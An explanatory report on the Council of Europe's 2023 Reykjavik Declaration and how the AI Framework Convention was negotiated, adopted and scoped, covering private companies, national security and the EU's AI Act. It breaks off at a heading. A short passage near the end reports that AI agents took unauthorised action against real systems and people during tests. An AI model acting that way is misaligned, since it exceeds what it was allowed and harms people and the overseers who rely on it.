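# The Council of Europe's 2023 Reykjavik Declaration and its commitment to an AI convention

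## Why did Europe's leaders meet in Reykjavik, and what did they adopt?

The leaders of the Council of Europe's 46 member states adopted the Reykjavik Declaration, a political statement titled "United around our values", at a summit in Iceland on 16 and 17 May 2023. Russia's war against Ukraine is its most prominent subject, but more of the text deals with democracy, human rights and the organisation's own work. One clause commits the leaders to finishing an international treaty on artificial intelligence, the AI Convention, which the organisation adopted a year later.

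### The Council of Europe

Ten western European states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sits in Strasbourg and is separate from the European Union and from the European Council, where EU leaders meet. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, as do Britain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and others. It works mostly by drafting treaties, which governments can choose whether to join. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws that apply directly inside its member countries. It had drawn up more than 200 treaties by 2022, when seven senior political figures reviewed the organisation's future in the *Report of the High-level Reflection Group* (Council of Europe, 2022). The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member has to join. Individuals who believe that a state has violated the Convention can take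 their case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose final judgments bind that state.

The Committee of Ministers takes the organisation's decisions. It consists of the members' foreign ministers, who normally meet once a year, and their deputies in Strasbourg, who do the work in between. Its presidency passes to a different country every six months. Members of national parliaments sit in the Parliamentary Assembly, which advises on draft treaties and can press the ministers to act but cannot overrule them. A Secretary General heads the staff. Presidents and prime ministers have no regular seat in these bodies. According to Europewatchdog, a website about the organisation, they meet only when a decision seems to need the highest level of government.

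A declaration by such a meeting is a promise about policy that no parliament has to approve and no court enforces. A treaty takes longer but creates legal obligations. States negotiate a text, the Committee of Ministers adopts it, and the organisation opens it for signature. A government that signs shows that it means to join and must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The treaty's terms bind it only once it has ratified the treaty, a formal act of consent that usually follows a vote in the national parliament, and enough states have ratified for the treaty to enter into force. Ratification can take years. The Council of Europe opened its convention on violence against women for signature in 2011, and 37 members had ratified it by October 2022, according to the Reflection Group's report. Hungary and Latvia were among those that had signed but not ratified.

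### The road to the summit

Council of Europe leaders had held only three summits before Reykjavik. They met in Vienna in 1993, after the fall of the Berlin Wall, to settle how the new democracies of central and eastern Europe would join, and agreed to create a single full-time human rights court. In Strasbourg in 1997, when the Council had 40 members, they backed the idea of a Commissioner for Human Rights. The third summit, held in Warsaw on 16 and 17 May 2005, eighteen years before Reykjavik, produced a political declaration and an action plan, both of which appear in Agence Europe's *Warsaw Declaration* (2005). The Council had 46 members then, as it did in 2023, but Russia was one of them and Montenegro was not yet a state.

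Russia's membership had caused trouble for years before 2022. The Council of Europe's two main bodies split over the annexation of Crimea in 2014, according to *Evaluation of the implementation of the Reykjavík Declaration* (Bernard, Ackermann and colleagues, 2025), a study by consultants whom the Council hired. The Parliamentary Assembly imposed sanctions on Russia, but the Committee of Ministers did not. Russia responded by withholding its contributions, which worsened an existing budget crisis. It returned to the Assembly in 2019 under new procedures. In 2017, the Assembly had asked for a fourth summit, without result.

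The full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 ended the argument about Russia. The Committee of Ministers suspended Russia the next day and expelled it on 16 March, the first time it had expelled a member. The remaining 46 states agreed to cover the missing contributions between them. Secretary General Marija Pejčinović Burić later wrote in her annual report, quoted in Agence Europe's *Not to exclude Russia would have compromised credibility of Council of Europe*, that keeping Russia in would have stretched the organisation's credibility "past the breaking point". In the same report she called for a fourth summit.

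Ireland pushed for the summit after taking over the presidency of the Committee of Ministers in May 2022. In June, at the ministers' invitation, Pejčinović Burić set up the High-level Reflection Group, chaired by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Its members included Federica Mogherini, the former EU foreign policy chief. In October the group recommended a summit "at the earliest possible opportunity", and regular summits after that. It wanted the leaders to recommit to the organisation's founding values and define its place in a Europe at war. None of the five chapters in the group's report is about technology. The AI treaty in the Declaration came instead from a committee in Strasbourg that was already negotiating it.

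The Committee of Ministers decided on 7 November 2022 to hold the summit in Reykjavik, according to an Irish minister's account in the records of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2022). Irish foreign minister Simon Coveney and Icelandic prime minister Katrín Jakobsdóttir announced the decision together, according to the Italian news agency AgenSIR (2022). The committee chose Reykjavik because Iceland was about to take over the presidency, which it would hold until 17 May 2023.

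Several institutions can claim to have proposed the summit. A month after it, the Committee of Ministers credited the Parliamentary Assembly with an "initiating role" (Council of Europe, 2023). But the Assembly's request had been pending for five years, and Bernard and colleagues are surely right that the war led to the meeting after long discussion.

### What the leaders adopted

The Committee of Ministers negotiated the Council of Europe's *Reykjavík Declaration* (2023) before the summit, so the presidents and prime ministers did little drafting in Reykjavik. The final version is dated 12 May, four days before the summit opened. Its 45 numbered paragraphs begin with eight introductory ones, followed by sections on Ukraine and accountability, the organisation's values, current and future challenges, its own role and reform, and "the Europe we want". Five appendices go into more detail.

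Much of the wording is loose, with phrases such as "commit to strengthening" and "continue supporting." Bernard and colleagues attribute this to conflicting positions among members, who could finish on time by keeping the language vague. Unlike the Warsaw leaders, the Reykjavik leaders did not adopt an action plan alongside their declaration, so the staff and the Committee of Ministers had to work out afterwards who should do what, and by when.

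The most concrete result was the Register of Damage for Ukraine, the subject of the first appendix. It records claims by people, companies and the Ukrainian state for losses from the invasion. It does not pay compensation, but the leaders described it as the first part of a future compensation system, which might include a claims commission and a fund. The Register is legally an "enlarged partial agreement", which lets some members go ahead without the others and lets non-member states join them. It began taking claims on 2 April 2024. A year later the organisation expected six to eight million claims in all, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on follow-up to the Reykjavík Declaration* (2025).

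Sources differ on how many states backed the Register. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states meeting in Reykjavik with Ukraine agree*, written as the summit closed, gives 41 states. On 17 May 2023 Ukraine's deputy justice minister, Iryna Mudra, put the number at 43 countries and the EU, in a post that the Russian state agency TASS relayed. The official figure on 14 May 2024, in the Council of Europe's *Report on follow-up to the Reykjavík Declaration* (2024), was the same. Agence Europe most likely counted the EU among its 41 and left out Andorra, Bulgaria and Switzerland, which had only announced that they would join. Adding those three gives 44, which matches the other two counts when the EU is included.

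The second appendix concerns Ukraine's children. The leaders promised to work for the immediate return of children Russia had deported or transferred, and to protect the many who had fled to other member states. They also noted the International Criminal Court's arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin and his commissioner for children. A consultation group on these children began work in November 2023, and the Secretary General appointed a special envoy in February 2025.

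The leaders set out ten Reykjavik Principles for Democracy in the Declaration's third appendix, covering free elections, independent courts and parliaments, the separation of powers, the fight against corruption, freedom of expression and room for civil society to work. Little in them was new to governments that had already joined the European Convention on Human Rights. Their purpose was to have every leader restate the rules when, as the Declaration admits, some members were backsliding on democracy. The Committee of Ministers then created a steering committee on democracy to help put the principles into practice.

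In the fourth appendix, the leaders recommitted to the Convention and its Court. They accepted an "unconditional obligation" to abide by final judgments in cases against their own countries, and conceded that the Court did not have enough money for its workload. Agence Europe noted that Britain agreed to this language while openly questioning the Court's power to halt expulsions of migrants to Rwanda. The Council of Europe's ordinary budget then rose from €264 million in 2023 to €299 million in 2024, which Bernard and colleagues calculate as an increase of 11 per cent after inflation.

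The leaders agreed on less about the environment, the subject of the last appendix. They launched a "Reykjavík process" to strengthen work on the links between human rights, pollution, climate change and biodiversity loss, but did not commit to a treaty. Bernard and colleagues found progress slower here than on Ukraine, because members disagreed about what to do, and civil society groups complained of low ambition.

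AI takes up very little of what the leaders adopted. The main text runs to well over 2,500 words and mentions AI once, in a fifteen-word clause on the AI Convention at the end of paragraph 29, which is about digital technology in general. Democracy, the Court and the environment each have an appendix, but AI does not. The Council of Europe's *Reykjavik Summit* page summarises the results without naming AI, referring only to tools for challenges "in the area of technology and the environment".

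### Who had reservations

Agence Europe reported that four members, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Hungary and Serbia, had reservations about all or part of the Declaration, but that none had gone so far as to oppose it. A reservation to a treaty changes a state's obligations under that treaty. Because the Declaration creates no legal duties, a reservation to it only records that a government disagrees with a passage or reads it in a particular way.

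Official documents confirm part of Agence Europe's list and add Türkiye, which it left out. In footnotes to both the 2024 and 2025 follow-up reports, Hungary refers to its "national reservation" to the Declaration and Türkiye to its "reservations". Armenia, in a 2025 footnote, refers instead to an explanatory statement that the organisation had circulated on 11 May 2023, before the summit. The press report is the only evidence for Azerbaijan and Serbia. All five countries, together with Bosnia and Herzegovina, appear on Mudra's list of members that had not signed up to the Register.

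In footnotes to the Council of Europe's 2024 report, Hungary pointed out that it had not joined the Register and argued that only a unanimous decision should allow the organisation to take part in creating a special tribunal for the crime of aggression. In a footnote to the whole report, Türkiye reserved the right to interpret the document in line with Turkish law and rejected any commitment under agreements or mechanisms it has not joined. Neither report includes the content of Armenia's statement.

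No government attached a footnote to the paragraph on AI in either year, so an objection to the AI commitment is unlikely. It remains possible because the footnotes refer to the reservations without reproducing them. Türkiye's wording is broad enough to cover the AI Convention, but this makes no practical difference, since a state that does not join a treaty has no obligations under it.

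## What exactly did the leaders promise on AI?

The leaders promised to finish the AI Convention "as a priority". They set no date and said almost nothing about what the treaty should contain. Negotiators in Strasbourg had already been working on it for about a year. They had a deadline of 15 November 2023, and foreign ministers had told them to move quickly. The Reykjavik Declaration added the backing of presidents and prime ministers.

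### The wording of paragraph 29

In paragraph 29, a single sentence of just under a hundred words, the leaders acknowledge the "positive impact and opportunities" that new technologies create and recognise a need to reduce the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The only harm they describe more precisely is new forms of violence against women and vulnerable groups that modern technologies generate and amplify. They give no examples, but sexual deepfakes and online stalking would fit this description.

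The leaders then "commit to ensuring a leading role for the Council of Europe" in setting digital standards, "including by" finalising the AI Convention. The treaty is the only means to that role that they name. The European Union was competing for the same role. It was negotiating its AI Act, a law with detailed rules that would apply directly in 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, and the leaders did not explain how the two sets of rules should fit together. They warn against duplicated work and competing standards in paragraph 37 of the declaration, but there they are discussing the UN and the OSCE, a security organisation.

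The leaders promised "finalising" the treaty, which covers completing the text and perhaps adopting it. They did not promise to sign or ratify it, so a government could keep the promise in full and never join. In paragraph 35, they also promised to campaign for more ratifications of Council of Europe conventions, but those campaigns are aimed at non-member states and are not specific to AI.

The leaders also left open whether the treaty should cover private companies or national security, and who should check that governments comply. The only clue to the treaty's strength is the term "framework convention". Such a convention sets general principles and duties and lets each party choose how to carry them out, so it usually demands less than a treaty with detailed rules. An early 2023 Council of Europe overview of AI work still had "Framework" in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark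 unsettled points. The Declaration has no brackets, though this may only reflect where the talks already stood.

### What force the promise had

Like the rest of the Declaration, the promise created no legal duty. If the negotiations had collapsed, the leaders would have broken only a political promise. Each government also remained free to argue for as weak or as strong a text as it liked.

Several of the states negotiating the treaty in the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) had not made the promise. The committee's first mandate, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), gave each member state one vote and let the EU, Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico, the United States and Israel take part without a vote. The United States, Canada, Mexico and Israel all attended the January 2023 meeting, according to *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial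 Intelligence* (2023), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce, which was an observer.

These states had influence despite having no vote. CAI's list of decisions (Council of Europe, 2022) records that it set up a drafting group of potential parties to the treaty in September 2022, and the Council of Europe wanted the treaty to have global reach. The members could have outvoted the United States, but they would have risked losing the country with the largest AI companies as a party, and the Declaration could not hold it to a timetable.

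The 46 governments had agreed on the clause and the rest of the Declaration by 12 May and kept the text confidential until the summit's last day.

### Four years of preparation

The idea of an AI treaty predated the summit by four years. Foreign ministers meeting in Helsinki on 17 May 2019 asked their deputies to find out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. That September the Committee of Ministers gave the job to a new body, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). Its mandate, set out in the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), ran until the end of 2021.

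CAHAI noted in a November 2020 draft of its feasibility study, published by the Council of Europe, that neither scientists nor international organisations had agreed on a definition of AI. It completed the study in December 2020, consulted outside groups the following spring, and on 3 December 2021 delivered a list of possible elements for a treaty.

The list was more ambitious than anything in paragraph 29. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), CAHAI wanted a treaty that would sort AI systems into low, high and unacceptable risk and ban uses in the last group. CAHAI drew attention to mass surveillance and to social scoring, in which an AI system rates people to decide who gets essential services. The leaders mentioned neither in Reykjavik. The treaty would also give people the right to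 know when they were dealing with an AI system, to choose a human instead, and to seek a remedy from a national authority. CAHAI left deepfakes to separate, more specialised rules.

It also left out national defence and proposed letting countries outside the Council of Europe join, according to *The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI*, an analysis written soon afterwards. Civil society groups that had followed the work for two years were disappointed, and argued in AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement ahead of negotiations on legal framework on AI* that the recommendations fell short of what full protection of human rights required. One of them, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, objected to the exclusion of military and national security uses.

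In Hamburg on 21 May 2021, before CAHAI had finished its work, the ministers decided to "give priority" to a legal framework for AI, two years before the leaders also called it a priority. They then created CAI to negotiate the framework, with a mandate from January 2022 to the end of 2024, although the last year was provisional. The mandate listed one product, an "appropriate legal instrument" on AI, due by 15 November 2023.

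CAI first met in Rome on 4–6 April 2022. It elected Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official, as chair and Gregor Strojin of Slovenia, the former chair of CAHAI, as his deputy. The mandate called for a framework that "can be composed of" a binding treaty, but did not firmly require one. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), the committee unanimously recommended a legally binding instrument, open to interested non-members. Foreign ministers welcomed this in Turin on 20 May and told their deputies to "speedily proceed". On 30 June the Committee of Ministers passed the instruction on to CAI, asking for either a convention or a framework convention based on general principles. CAI had held five full meetings by the end of April 2023, according to a Council of Europe timeline (2024).

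In an overview from early 2023, the Council of Europe said it expected the treaty to be adopted by the November 2023 deadline. But the European Commission understood the deadline to be for a draft, and expected negotiations to last until 2024. The Commission's reading was more realistic, because the Committee of Ministers could adopt the treaty only after CAI had delivered a text.

### The EU asks for a seat

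On 18 August 2022, after Schneider had circulated a first draft, the European Commission asked the EU's governments for authority to negotiate on the Union's behalf. Under the EU's founding treaties, only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or change their scope, and EU courts apply this to foreseeable rules as well as those already in force. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and saw a "very significant overlap" between that proposal and Schneider's draft, so it concluded that the Union should negotiate, rather than its members separately.

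The Commission wanted a treaty fully consistent with present and future EU law. It also wanted the Union to have the right to join as a party, and a "disconnection clause" that would let EU countries apply EU law instead of the treaty in their dealings with one another. ICC reported that by January 2023 Commission officials were taking an active part in the talks. For the 27 EU leaders among the 46, keeping the promise therefore depended partly on the Commission, whose stated aim in the talks was to protect the AI Act.

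### Where the clause came from

The Parliamentary Assembly had called for a binding AI instrument in 2020, according to the Council of Europe's overview, but its political affairs committee asked for much less when it prepared for the summit. *The Reykjavik Summit of the Council of Europe* (O'Loughlin, 2022), the committee's report by Irish member Fiona O'Loughlin, contains a draft recommendation that the committee approved unanimously on 13 December 2022. In its only sentence on AI, the committee asks the leaders to back the organisation's work on AI, data protection, gender equality and protection against gender-based violence and discrimination, without mentioning a treaty. The leaders also grouped digital technology with violence against women, and may have taken this from the Assembly. But violence against women was already high on the organisation's agenda, so the resemblance could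 be a coincidence.

The High-level Reflection Group, which had recommended the summit, gave AI even less space. Its report for the Council of Europe mentions AI only in a footnote, which lists the draft AI treaty among several areas where the organisation's conventions need to connect with EU legislation. None of the group's 30 recommendations concerns AI. The ministers had asked for the group at the same Turin session where they told their deputies to press ahead with the treaty. They left AI out of the group's terms of reference, most likely because work on the treaty was already under way.

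O'Loughlin's committee wanted climate change to be a separate item on the summit's agenda and asked the leaders to support a binding instrument on the right to a healthy environment. The leaders promised a treaty on AI but not one on the environment. The environmental instrument was still in a feasibility study, whereas the AI Convention had a mandate, a draft and a deadline, so promising to finish it required no new agreement among the 46 governments. The AI clause probably came from the Committee of Ministers, which negotiated the Declaration and had made AI a priority in 2021.

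### Old instruction or new commitment?

The clause's wording repeated instructions from the ministers, who had already given the work priority, asked for speed and decided on a binding treaty. The ministers had also set a deadline, which the leaders left out, so CAI's mandate was more specific than the Declaration about what negotiators had to deliver and when.

CAI's next mandate, the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), supports this reading. It postponed the deadline to 30 April 2024. It gave the draft convention the top priority ranking, but gave the same ranking to a non-binding method for assessing the risks of AI systems. The committee's support staff stayed at one and a half posts, and its budget for full meetings rose only from €178,400 in 2023 to €180,500 in 2024. The committee got four three-day meetings in 2024 instead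 of the single two-day meeting planned earlier, but an unfinished treaty would have needed more meetings anyway. The first task in the new mandate was to take account of the Reykjavik Declaration, but the old mandate had opened with a similar line about the decisions in Hamburg, so this looks like routine drafting.

The Reykjavik Declaration raised the instruction to a higher level, which put more pressure on governments to finish the treaty. Foreign ministers run the Committee of Ministers, but many of the delegates to CAI's first meeting came from ministries of justice, the interior, the economy or digital affairs, which do not answer to foreign ministers. Presidents and prime ministers can direct all of these ministries. They had also met in this format only three times before, and letting the treaty fail after naming it in their declaration would have been more embarrassing than missing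 a committee's deadline. The leaders did not change what CAI had to produce or help settle what the treaty should say.

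## How was the convention finished within a year?

Negotiators completed the AI Convention in March 2024, ten months after the Reykjavik summit, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, a year to the day after the summit closed. They missed their first deadline, 15 November 2023, by four months but finished before the second, 30 April 2024. They reached agreement mainly by letting each government choose how to deal with private companies and by not requiring any government to apply the treaty to national security.

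### Who negotiated

The negotiators in the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) came from the 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-member states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* also lists UNESCO, the OECD, universities, companies, trade associations and civil society groups as participants. The human rights organisation Global Partners Digital (2023) had followed the work as an observer since 2021.

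Observers could attend CAI's full meetings, but governments negotiated much of the wording in a closed drafting group that CAI had set up in September 2022 for potential parties to the treaty. Euractiv, a Brussels news site, reported in January 2023 that the United States had asked for this arrangement to keep its negotiating positions from people outside government. Closed talks also make it easier for delegates to try out a concession and take it back.

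Civil society organisations objected to being left out. Before negotiations began in January 2023, civil society observers urged CAI to give them a meaningful part in the process, especially groups representing marginalised people, according to *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL took part in CAI as the expert for the Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe.

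CAI published drafts at intervals, so outsiders could follow how the text changed. But the drafts do not show which governments were behind rival proposals, and most evidence about national positions comes from the press.

### Four drafts in fourteen months

At the time of the summit, CAI was working from the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which its chair, Thomas Schneider, had prepared with the organisation's staff that January. The committee planned to examine the preamble and the chapter on follow-up at its February meeting, according to *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*.

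The committee had settled little else by the summer. On 7 July, seven weeks after the leaders promised to finish the treaty, Schneider, the committee's chair, issued the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), following a first reading. Asterisks marked the provisions that he and the staff had written and the committee had not yet discussed. They appeared on 21 of the 34 articles, including all of the first 16, which covered the definition of AI, the treaty's scope, its principles, remedies and risk management.

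A second reading produced the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December. Its scope article now contained three options on private companies, four on national security and a separate proposal on defence. CAI finalised the text at its March 2024 meeting, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The resulting *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), published by the Council of Europe and dated 15 March, has a single version of the scope article, so the negotiators had resolved their main disputes in under three months.

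### Private companies

Companies build most AI systems and use them to make decisions about jobs, loans and housing, so a treaty limited to governments would miss many of the ways AI can affect people's rights. But human rights treaties bind states, and a government with no general AI law for companies might not want a treaty to commit it to passing one. Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the United States was pushing to exempt the private sector and that the European Commission was trying to keep it in. The Commission probably had less reason to oppose broad coverage, because the AI Act was going to impose duties on companies in the EU anyway.

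The wording on companies changed as follows:

| Draft | How it dealt with private companies |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe, January 2023 | The treaty applies "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". |
| Council of Europe, July 2023 | The treaty applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, with no mention of who runs them. |
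| Council of Europe, December 2023 | Option A: nearly the same as July. Option B: the treaty applies to public authorities, and states take "appropriate steps" on companies. Option C: the treaty applies to everyone, but states only have to "address progressively" the risks from companies. |
| Council of Europe, March 2024 | The treaty applies to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, states must "address risks and impacts" and declare how they will do so. |

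The January draft was less strict than its scope article suggests. Its article on AI in essential services such as health care, housing and finance only required states to make companies comply with their existing legal duties on human rights. The July draft dropped the phrase about private actors, but this did not narrow the treaty, because a rule that covers AI systems in general also covers those that companies run. The main retreat came between December and March, when the negotiators settled on something close to Option B.

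The negotiators added to Option B a requirement that each state declare, when it signs or ratifies the treaty, whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". A state cannot openly choose to do nothing or use the choice to escape its existing human rights obligations. But the draft does not define appropriate measures, and a state may amend its declaration at any time, so a new government could replace a strong commitment with a weaker one.

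This arrangement let the United States and the EU accept the same article while planning to do different things. It also meant the treaty's effect on companies would depend heavily on declarations not yet written.

### National security and defence

In the January 2023 draft, Schneider excluded only national defence. The Council of Europe's founding statute already keeps defence outside the organisation's work, so governments had little reason to object. In July he removed defence from the scope article. He proposed letting states make exceptions to the treaty's principles for national security, defence, public morals, economic interests and several other reasons, provided their own law and their international obligations already allowed it. The list was long, but the treaty would still have applied to security agencies in principle.

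In a joint statement that ECNL published on 4 July, civil society groups opposed any blanket exemption for defence or national security. They were concerned that police and intelligence services can use AI to watch large numbers of people, who may never find out and so cannot complain. In the statement, which the Swiss digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) also published, they argued that the treaty should not turn rights from other conventions into "mere principles".

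Governments generally regard national security as their own business, and within the EU it remains the responsibility of each member state. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the Commission was seeking the broadest possible national security exemption while defending the convention's coverage of companies. Civil society therefore agreed with the Commission on companies but opposed it on national security.

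The options in the Council of Europe's December draft differed in how much discretion they gave each state. Under Option A, a state would not have to apply the treaty when protecting "essential national security interests", as long as it respected international law and democratic institutions. A variant left out the condition about democratic institutions. Under Option B, a state could take whatever measures "it determines are necessary", consistent with its international obligations. Option C let states restrict particular provisions when necessary, but the rest of the treaty would still have applied.

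The negotiators chose a looser version of Option A. The Council of Europe's March draft drops the word "essential", so any national security interest qualifies. It also grants the exemption "with the understanding that" a state respects international law, where the earlier wording said "if". A state that broke human rights law would have lost the exemption under the earlier wording, but this is less clear under the new one, although the state would still be breaking human rights law. The March draft also excludes national defence entirely, in a sentence that closely follows the organisation's statute.

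### The EU's AI Act

The Council of Europe's July draft included the disconnection clause that the Commission wanted. The clause would have kept EU countries from having to apply two sets of rules to the same AI systems. For example, France would have followed the AI Act in its dealings with Germany and the treaty in its dealings with Switzerland.

Non-EU governments had reason to be wary of this clause, because it would let more than half of the Council of Europe's members set the treaty aside among themselves, and the EU could later change its own rules without consulting anyone else. In the December draft, the clause was in square brackets because the committee had not agreed on it. A new sentence before it would have let any parties with their own agreement on the subject apply that agreement to each other, which made the clause look less like a privilege for the EU.

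The EU's size caused a further problem. The treaty would create a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that had joined. Council of Europe staff proposed giving the EU one vote there for each of its member states that had joined, as long as those states did not vote themselves. If all 27 joined, the EU could outvote the other parties unless at least 27 of them attended. The negotiators also had to decide how to count an EU signature.

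The timing of the EU's AI Act helped. EU lawmakers reached a political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023, ten days before the date on CAI's draft, so the Commission knew which rules it had to protect in the last round of treaty talks.

### The Parliamentary Assembly's opinion

The Committee of Ministers sent the draft, dated 15 March 2024, to the Parliamentary Assembly on 20 March. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* records that the Assembly adopted its Opinion No. 303 on 18 April by 66 votes to none, with no abstentions. Fewer than a quarter of the Assembly's 306 members took part in the vote.

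The ministers' deputies "took note with appreciation" of its opinion, according to the annotated agenda in the Council of Europe's *133rd Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2024), and had the treaty on their agenda again on 30 April. They then approved the text and passed it to the ministers.

### Adoption on 17 May 2024

The ministers met in Strasbourg during celebrations of the Council of Europe's 75th anniversary. Under the agenda, they would adopt the main decisions without debate. According to the Council of Europe's *Minutes of the sitting held at the Palais de l'Europe, Strasbourg* (2024), the chair, Liechtenstein's foreign minister Dominique Hasler, explained that adopting the agenda would also adopt the decisions attached to it, including the one on the AI Convention. She asked for comments on the agenda and, when there were none, declared the agenda and the decisions adopted.

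The lack of comment shows that no government wanted to block the treaty, but it is weak evidence of enthusiasm, because the deputies had already done the negotiating. The deputies had failed to agree on a declaration for the anniversary after one delegation opposed it. Hasler then presented it in the name of the presidency, with the support of at least 41 members.

In the same set of decisions, the ministers endorsed their deputies' report, "Reykjavík – one year on". In it, the Council of Europe called the completion of the treaty "a major achievement of our Organisation" and presented it as evidence that the organisation had "maintained its leading role" in digital standards. This wording closely follows paragraph 29 of the Declaration. The report's paragraph on the treaty does not mention the compromises on companies and national security.

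The ministers also went beyond the leaders' promise to finish the treaty by telling their deputies to promote "wide signature and ratification by member and non-member States".

### What governments said about it

All 46 members spoke at the session, each for up to three minutes. Most focused on Ukraine, and many condemned the shooting of Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, two days earlier. Twenty-six members, including Liechtenstein, mentioned the AI Convention, and none criticised it.

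Many member states treated the convention as proof that the Council of Europe was still useful. Britain called it "a perfect example of this Council evolving to tackle 21st century problems", and Ireland and Belgium made much the same point. France and Türkiye stressed that it was the first treaty of its kind. Spain linked it directly to what the leaders had agreed in Reykjavik. Italy listed it among the goals achieved since the summit, but pointed out that the negotiations had begun under the Italian presidency in 2022.

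Serbia announced that it would join the treaty "in the nearest future". It also told the meeting that it "did not join" the Reykjavik Declaration, a stronger position than the reservations Agence Europe had reported. It dissociated itself from the decisions on carrying out the Declaration, which included the instruction to promote the AI Convention. Serbia evidently saw the treaty as separate from the summit.

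Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and the summit's host, Iceland, were among the 20 members that did not mention the treaty. The EU's representative, Commission vice-president Margaritis Schinas, did not mention it either, although the Commission had spent more than a year negotiating it. Speakers had little time and a war to discuss, so these omissions probably reflect priorities more than opposition. The American ambassador, Denise Bauer, said her government had appreciated taking part in talks on a "shared vision" for AI, but did not say whether it would sign the treaty.

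The one critic was Gerhard Ermischer, president of the Conference of INGOs. He named the treaty as one of three projects whose strong initial commitment was "watered down considerably" in drafting. The drafts mostly support his claim, and not only in the disputed provisions on companies and security. In January 2023 the text included a right to human review of AI decisions that affect people's rights. By March 2024 it included only "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" under existing law. The July draft required states to create ways of banning or suspending unacceptable uses of AI, but the March draft required them only to assess whether they needed to. An article protecting whistleblowers was still in the December draft, in brackets, but was later removed.

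Some changes, however, added obligations. The March draft had a new article on reporting by the parties. It also included a firm requirement that people be able to complain to a competent authority, which had been absent from the July draft and in brackets in the December draft.

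## What does the convention require, and has it taken effect?

Governments that join the AI Convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they can largely decide how. The treaty was not in force in December 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The only one recorded by late October was from the European Union, which is not a member.

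### What governments have to do

The Council of Europe (2024) adopted a treaty of 36 articles that places duties on governments. Companies have no duties under it until a government passes a law or takes some other step. Governments should do more where harm from AI would be more serious or more likely.

The treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Inference separates AI from most ordinary software, which follows rules a programmer wrote. A chatbot and a model that scores loan applicants both count. The negotiators based this definition on one the OECD had updated in November 2023. The EU's AI Act also follows the OECD, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), so the two laws should cover much the same technology.

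The treaty's seven principles vary in strength. Governments must take measures to ensure adequate transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content, and accountability for harm to human rights. The principles on dignity, equality and privacy mostly restate what other human rights law already requires. Governments only have to act "as appropriate" on reliability, and the treaty merely calls on them to set up supervised environments where developers can test new systems.

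Suppose a welfare agency relies on an AI system to refuse someone a disability benefit. If the system could significantly affect human rights, the government must ensure that the agency documents the system and, where appropriate, informs the applicant. The applicant must also get enough information to contest the decision and be able to complain to a competent authority, but only as far as the government's existing international obligations require these remedies and its legal system allows them. Governments need only "seek to ensure", where it suits the context, that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

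Each party must also have measures to find and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life. These must take account of the system's intended use and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also include testing before first use and after significant changes, and consultation with people whose rights are at stake. The treaty does not specify whether developers, users or regulators do this work. Unlike the AI Act, it does not list banned or high-risk uses.

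Checking compliance is mainly a national job. Each party must have at least one independent oversight body with enough powers, expertise and money. Parties also report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, but it cannot punish a party. Governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Individuals can still take a Council of Europe member to the European Court of Human Rights, but only for violating the older European Convention on Human Rights.

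A government cannot opt out of individual articles when it joins. The treaty allows only one reservation, which lets federal states limit their obligations to fit the division of power between central and regional government. The United States, Canada and Switzerland could use it. Any party can leave the treaty with three to four months' notice.

### What the treaty does not cover

Parties do not have to apply the treaty to national security, and it excludes defence altogether. An intelligence service that searches phone records with AI would normally be exempt, while a police force that uses AI to investigate burglaries would not. The treaty does not define national security, so governments will have to decide whether uses such as face recognition at an airport are exempt, at least until the Conference of the Parties offers guidance.

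Research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two leading AI developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Tests like these could bring an unreleased model within the treaty if they put people's rights at risk.

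### The choice on private companies

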